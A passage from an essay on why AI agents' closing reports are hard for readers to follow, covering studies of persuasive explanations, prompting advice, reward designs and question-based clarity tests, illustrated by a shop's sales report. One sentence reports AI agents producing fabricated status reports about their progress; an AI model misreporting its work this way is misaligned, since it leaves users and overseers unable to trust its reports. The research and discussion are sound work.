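This is a sound objection to using clarity as a measure of honesty. But the two are separate in the safety argument, and a checker at least knows what to look for when a claim is clear. Someone with the session record can check whether the agent opened every month's report, but they can't check "reconciled through the gate" until they know what it means. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people had both an AI's explanation and the evidence, and one participant reported sometimes spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanation.

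A supervisor with no way to check is in a weaker position. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group of 25 saw the answers with a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures:

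| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only five, so Palod and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. The five-point increase could also be due to chance, since there were only about 100 wrong answers per group. Still, participants who read a one-sided argument accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

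### Better explanations may also be more persuasive

A model that learns to explain well may also learn to persuade well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated language models as more persuasive and reliable than human advisers. Arguing for the truth helped the human advisers more clearly than it helped the models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

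Fuller explanations don't always lead to more agreement. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people most trusted the system that gave the fullest explanations, but they agreed most often, 89% of the time, with the one that gave only review comments. The fuller explanations may have given them more to question.

The results from Palod and colleagues also suggest a partial solution. When the explanation included the case against the answer, people accepted the fewest wrong answers and still accepted more right ones than people who saw no explanation. A report to the shop owner could do something similar by listing the months the agent hadn't checked. But people shown both sides still accepted 47% of the wrong answers, so a two-sided explanation doesn't replace checking.

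### Whether better models will solve the problem

If the next models write clearly anyway, there is less reason to worry. Users of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reported markedly clearer writing. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* collects their reactions, including one from Craig Falls of the trading firm Jane Street, who says earlier models became harder to follow the longer they worked, while this one stays readable. Every's *Fable 5.1 Vibe Check*, based on about a week of testing, also found less of the typical AI style. However, Falls was endorsing the product for its launch, and none of these people measured readers' comprehension.

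The improvement came at least partly from deliberate work by developers. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company had heard the complaints and was "actively working on reducing Claude-speak". The improvement therefore suggests that developers can reduce the problem when they try, but it is only weak evidence that the problem would fade without that effort.

More capable models aren't always easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often weaker models could finish a problem when given part of the reasoning from one of 12 open models. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness to the weaker models. Across all 12, the more accurate models tended to have slightly less useful reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception, with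 the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning. The study covers working notes read by other models, so reports for people might show a different pattern.

### Readers who learn the models' vocabulary

Readers may instead adapt by learning the agents' vocabulary. Yuntian Deng, the computer scientist who recommends this, told the University of Waterloo that words like "byte-identical" and phrases ending in "-gated" now turn up in Deng's own speech. Learning the terms is a reasonable solution for someone who works with agents all day.

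Learning the common terms is a poor solution for people who read agents' output only occasionally. If learning them takes 90 minutes and saves ten seconds per message, a reader recovers the time after 540 messages. That takes 18 working days for a programmer who reads 30 messages a day, but 27 years for somebody who reads 20 a year. Many people are closer to the second case. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but made only 1.7% of the commits.

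Newcomers would also see the vocabulary in messages from colleagues who had forgotten it was ever unfamiliar, as the curse of knowledge predicts, and they might have to use it themselves. The reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey judged newcomers with AI-written code largely by how they took part in the review, so a newcomer who can't explain a phrase in their own pull request will make a bad impression.

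If regular users learned to read this style, developers would also be less likely to notice the problem. The people who test a model and report back to its developers are mostly regular users, and once they can read "load-bearing" and "gated on" without effort, they have less reason to complain. The shop owner would still depend on a regular user to find out what the agent had done.

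## Ways to make models write for the reader, and to test whether they do

The shop owner wouldn't need to learn the agent's vocabulary if the agent wrote differently. The easiest thing to change is the prompt.

### Instructions in the prompt

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions that developers can paste into a prompt to make models write for the reader. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model's writing can become hard to follow after many tool calls, with dense shorthand and references to reasoning the user never saw. The suggested instruction tells the model that its final summary is for a reader who "didn't see any of that". The model should open with the outcome, write complete sentences, spell out terms, and drop strings of hyphenated words and "labels you made up earlier". It may still use shorthand between tool calls.

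Anthropic also says the model should keep a report short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, not by compressing the sentences. By that standard, the message to the owner should leave out "timezone drift ruled out" and explain "ghost-row gate".

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes the same fault. When a task runs long, the final answer may contain shorthand that the model first used in its reasoning or picked up from other agents. OpenAI suggests telling the model to write that answer from scratch for the intended reader, without copying or closely paraphrasing its reasoning. OpenAI's suggested prompt also tells the model that the user's screen collapses earlier progress messages once the final answer appears. If the agent defined "ghost rows" in one of those messages, the owner may never see the definition.

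These guides are good evidence that both companies saw the fault in their own models, but neither guide gives figures on how well its instructions work. Anthropic does report that a related instruction, which has the model check each claim of progress against a tool result, nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests. That result shows that the reports became more truthful, but not that they became easier to read.

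Naming a type of reader probably isn't enough. When Panigrahi and August asked models to write versions for five audiences, even the best model increased the amount of information at every step from one audience to the next for only 33% of the questions. In the experiment about Mary and the mouldy chips, a specific reminder helped more than general advice to consider everyone's mental state, which had little effect. So "The owner has seen the old total but not the code" should work better than "Write for a non-technical reader", though no published study seems to have compared such instructions on reports.

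Developers often know exactly what the user's screen shows. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends that developers whose products hide tool output tell the model so each time, and ask it to put anything the user needs into its reply. Otherwise, the model may have nothing in its context window to show that the user can't see the output.

Lists of banned words seem less promising, because nobody can list in advance the labels an agent will coin. A ban on "load-bearing" wouldn't prevent "slim-scan". Bans may also fail for the words they do list. Many users of Claude Code wrote rules against "load-bearing" into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and still reported the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. These complaints don't show how often such rules fail, because people whose rules worked had little reason to post. They are therefore too weak to support Jadhav's conclusion that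 the rules reach the model but have no effect, and that only a new model changes a habit.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid, and giving the reason. For example, "never use ellipses" is less effective than explaining that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. For the sales report, the reason might be that the owner has to decide today whether to trust the total.

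A fixed rule can also make an explanation worse. Claude Code's instructions used to limit docstrings to one short line, which leaves little room to explain why a filter exists. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says that Anthropic now prefers to let the model use its judgement.

Advice on using examples in prompts conflicts. Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer tone and format. But after a public conversation with Claude Code's developers, Willison noted that putting examples in the system prompt is now outdated advice for Fable 5 and similar models.

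Some people have the model look up a style guide before it writes anything for outsiders, and one user reports much better results, though without measurements. An agent could learn from a guide to commit messages that it should give a reason for the change, but not that the reader has never heard of ghost rows.

### Changing what the model sees

Instead of prompting a model to ignore part of its context window, developers can remove that part, as Zhang's software did with the hidden content in each scene.

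For a manual, this means giving a fresh model the finished code, a description of the reader and the reason for the change, and having it write from those. No one seems to have tested this on real documentation. Anthropic says in its guide that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to outperform a model criticising its own work, but the claim is about checking work against a specification, and Anthropic gives no figures.

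It is hard to decide what to tell the new model. If the old agent writes the briefing, it may well write "the ghost-row gate skips refund copies", and the new model will treat the label as established. If the new model gets only the code, it won't pick up the old agent's label, but it also won't know that refunds create the copies, so the manual won't explain why they are skipped.

A simple program could catch some of the labels by searching the briefing for phrases that appear in neither the owner's messages nor the code as it was before the session. It would flag "ghost row" but might miss "second pass", because a programmer may have used that phrase in the original code.

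Compaction, or summarising a long session, needs similar care. Anthropic offers an instruction for this that has the model keep names and exact wording but condense its own explanations much further. The summary could therefore keep the term "ghost rows" but lose its definition. The instruction also protects details that are hard to reconstruct, which might include the definition, but it would be safer to ask explicitly for the meaning of every term the agent has coined.

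### Rewarding a reader's success

Training could remove the need for such instructions. Opus 5.5 uses plainer wording than Opus 5, which suggests that developers can change the style. A more direct method is to reward a model when a reader successfully uses what it wrote, and researchers have tried this with descriptions of objects in photographs.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a model to write a phrase that would help a listener find an object in a photograph. The model saw a box around the object, but the listener did not. In some training runs, the listener was an ordinary vision model that pointed to a place in the picture. In others, it was a version trained on recordings of people's eye movements to estimate where a person would look after each word.

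The simplest reward was 1 if the listener found the object and 0 if not. Another paid each word for bringing the listener's gaze closer:

$$r_t=\frac{d_{t-1}-d_t}{d_0}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the gaze and the object after word $t$, and $d_0$ is the distance at the start. Suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels away, "man" moves it to 120 pixels away, and "pink" moves it to the right person. "Man" scores 0.4 and "pink" scores 0.6. If the phrase goes on to mention short brown hair, those words score nothing because the gaze has already arrived.

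Wright and Suhr then played each phrase to three people, who clicked on the object they thought it described. A phrase counted as a success if at least two of them clicked in the right place.

| Source of the phrases | Success with people | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for finding the object | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for each word's progress | 73.9% | 4.4 |
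| Gaze listener, reward for each word's progress | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Gaze listener, reward if the gaze ever reached the object | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 |

Rewarding the model when a machine listener found the right object also helped human listeners, who found 86% of the objects instead of 75%. But the model's phrases got longer, presumably because the reward didn't penalize extra words. People's own phrases worked best, and averaged only 3.4 words.

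A phrase that works for a machine can work less well for a person. Wright and Suhr tested every version with people as listeners and again with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision model not used in the training. They scored accuracy and length together on a scale where lower is better, 0 matches human phrases, and the model before training gets 1.41. With Qwen, the two models rewarded for each word's progress scored almost the same, 0.86 for the one trained with the ordinary listener and 0.87 for the one trained with the gaze listener. With people, they scored 1.08 and 0.99. Wright and Suhr take this as a sign that the model trained with the ordinary listener had picked up habits that make its phrases harder for people to understand.

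That gap is small, at 1.6 percentage points of success. The problem is clearer with a different reward, which gave credit only for the words up to the moment the listener first reached the object. With the ordinary listener, this reward produced two-word phrases that scored 0.99 with Qwen but 1.49 with people (lower is better), which was worse than before training. The gaze version, whose listener was trained on human eye movements, had the best score of all with Qwen, at 0.81, but scored 1.11 with people. So even with such a listener, the result still needs to be tested on people.

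For closing messages, the reader's task could be to answer questions. A reward might look like this:

$$R=q_{\text{with}}-q_{\text{without}}-\lambda\times\text{number of words}$$

where $q_{\text{with}}$ is the share of questions the reader answers correctly after reading the message, and $q_{\text{without}}$ is the share they get right without it. Subtracting the second share means the writer earns nothing for facts the reader could have guessed. In an invented case with four questions, the owner can answer one without any message, two after reading the agent's original 17 words, and all four after reading the clear 19-word version. With $\lambda=0.002$ the original earns about 0.22 and the clear version about 0.71.

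The penalty per word has to be small. With no penalty, the messages may grow longer, as the phrases for photographs did, but a large one brings back the pressure to compress that Clark and colleagues studied. No published study seems to have trained a model on reports in this way.

### Why a checklist is weaker than questions

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed a public test of clear writing that companies would compete on. They want an independent body to run it, because a company's own test might reward the same principles it used in training. In the simplest version, models would do existing summarising tasks, and graders would mark the summaries against a rubric listing the features of good technical writing. Skilled writers could help write the rubric.

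A rubric is easy to apply to thousands of texts, but a text can meet it without informing anyone. If one item is "defines its terms", the agent could get the mark by writing "The ghost-row gate is a gate that excludes ghost rows". A grader who has read the session would also find the message clear whatever it said. Training on the rubric would make these problems worse, since the model would learn to write whatever satisfies the graders.

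Asking readers questions avoids much of this. The reader gets only the message and what they would already know, and the answers come from the record of the session. For the sales report, the test might use these questions:

| Question for the owner | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| What was wrong with the report? | An undefined term, or a stray remark about time zones |
| What is the correct total? | A missing or confusing figure |
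| Is the fault still there? | A sentence that doesn't make clear what the agent did |
| Which other totals could the fault have affected? | A missing explanation of the cause |

The wording of the questions matters because a specific question can reveal part of the answer. "Why did the report count refunded orders twice?" tells the reader that refunded orders were counted twice, which the message itself should explain. Open questions are also more likely to detect leakage. If an owner reads "timezone drift ruled out" and, when asked what was wrong with the report, lists time zones, the remark has misled them even though it was true.

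Leakage may also slow readers down without causing any wrong answers, so the test should record how long they take.

*Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026), a research plan with no experiments, suggests a way to choose the questions. The writer would first state what readers should be able to do afterwards, as a verb and an object, such as "recall details" or "compare theories". For the owner this could be "decide whether to trust the total", and for the next programmer "change the filter safely". The paper also proposes that the software keep an explicit model of its audience, because a chatbot's memory of past conversations may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand.

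The test can catch a message that is clear but false. Its answer key comes from the session record, so readers who believe a false claim will answer a question about it wrongly.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Recruiting people to read every draft is slow and expensive, so a developer will want a model to answer the questions instead. The model could do this in a fresh session, with only the draft to read. Whether this works depends on what the model does when a word is used in a sense the draft doesn't explain.

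*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested this with contracts, where a clause often depends on a definition many pages away. In one agreement, a clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which another part of the agreement defines as only the names listed in an exhibit. Nothing in the clause suggests that the word has this narrow meaning. When asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly if it saw only the clause and correctly if it also saw the definition.

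Wu and Xiao wrote multiple-choice questions of this kind about contracts, the slang of 35 Reddit communities and the manual of a cryptocurrency exchange. They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, which let them control what sort of word each question was about. Three models answered the questions with and without the definitions.

When given no definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined everyday words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words in their usual sense. GPT-6 Astra's error rates were lower but followed the same order, at 37%, 13% and 4%. If people react similarly, an invented label like "ghost rows" may do less harm than calling a file of notes "the report", because readers can at least tell that they are missing something.

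The models' behaviour gave little indication of when they were wrong. DeepSeek initially answered 229 of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies incorrectly. Wu and Xiao then asked each question ten more times, and for 93 of the 229, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Its stated confidence didn't help identify errors with redefined everyday words. Given one wrong and one right answer, picking the less confident one as the error would have worked about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

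To test whether a message is clear, a developer should ask a model standing in for the reader what the message means, then compare its reply with an answer key. Asking the model whether the message is clear is less reliable, because a model that has silently taken "the report" to mean the sales report will probably say yes, even if the writer meant a different one.

Using several models may not help much either. On the questions both models answered, DeepSeek also made 78% of GPT-6 Astra's errors, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

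These models had to choose one of four answers, and none of the choices was that the text didn't contain the answer. They might notice more gaps with that option, so a test of closing messages should include it. Models also wrote most of the questions and answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources, both agreed with the key on 18 questions about the invented vocabularies, but only 13 about contracts and 3 about Reddit slang.

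The same experiment has a lesson for writers. Wu and Xiao compared four versions of the questions about the invented vocabularies:

| What DeepSeek V4 Flash received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No definition | 70% |
| The definition from the source | 97% |
| An explanation that a model drafted from the source | 95% |
| An explanation DeepSeek wrote from what it already knew | 71% |

The explanation written from prior knowledge fixed 86 errors but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones. Asking an agent to "define your terms" could fail in the same way if compaction has removed the original definition. The agent might fluently explain what "ghost rows" usually means, so the instruction should include checking the code or the session record.

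Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the right definition fixed only 163 of its 320 errors on the contract questions, and it made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model hadn't seen, and some of the questions were probably faulty.

A strong model may follow explanations that human readers can't, so some people suggest using a weak one as the reader, for example by training Claude Fable to explain things to the much smaller Claude Haiku. The objection is that a weak model gets confused in different ways from a person who lacks context. The shop owner can reason well but hasn't seen the session. A weak model might stumble over a subtraction that the owner does every day, and a writer trained to help it would learn to spell out sums.

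This objection is persuasive, though nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of confusion on real reports. A strong model that hasn't been shown the session imitates the owner better. It will still be too lenient on jargon, because it can interpret "gate" as engineers use it and may also work out what another model meant by "ghost-row". If it can't answer a question, the owner probably can't either, but a right answer is weaker evidence that the owner would understand.

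That makes models useful for a first check. A developer could discard drafts that fail it and test a sample of the rest on people who resemble the intended readers. If the model and the people disagree about which drafts are clearer, the model isn't a good stand-in for that audience. A small model might also help choose the questions. Given the answer key, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was fairly good at ranking the questions by how likely larger models were to get them wrong.

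### The sales report, rewritten

The agent's message to the owner read:

> Ghost-row gate now applied in the second pass; total is 940, not 990; timezone drift ruled out.

Suppose the total was for March. A commit message for the same work could say:

> Stop counting refunded orders twice in the monthly sales report
>
> When a customer returns something, the shop's software saves a second copy of the original order. The report added both copies but subtracted the refund only once. It now skips the second copy. The total for March falls from 990 to 940, and other months with refunds will fall too.
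>
> Time zones were not the cause, because sales made close to midnight were already in the right month.

The new message replaces "ghost-row gate" with a description of what the filter skips. It also replaces "the second pass" with "when adding up the orders", which is just as short and saves a programmer from searching the code. The old total stays because a commit message records a change, but it needs the month, which the owner knew and a programmer reading it next year won't. The new message also gives the reason for the change, which the original left out. It still mentions the time zones, since that could save the next person an hour, but the wording now makes clear what the agent checked.

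The manual needs a different text:

> The monthly total is the value of all orders minus refunds. When a customer returns something, the shop's software saves a second copy of the order under the same order number. The report leaves this copy out. If you add up the order records yourself, your total will be too high unless you count each order number only once.

The manual version leaves out both totals, because its readers never saw the old one and don't need March's figure to understand how the report works. It also leaves out the time zones, and it drops "now" because that word would suggest that the report used to work differently. The opening sentence says what the total measures, which the owner and the programmer already knew but a new accountant may not.

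The manual still mentions the copies, even though the report handles them correctly, because anyone who adds up the records by hand will run into them. An earlier draft might have said only "leave out the copies", but an accountant looking at the records couldn't tell which ones were copies. The order number lets the accountant identify them. To test the manual, the shop could give a new accountant ten records, two of them copies, and ask for the total.
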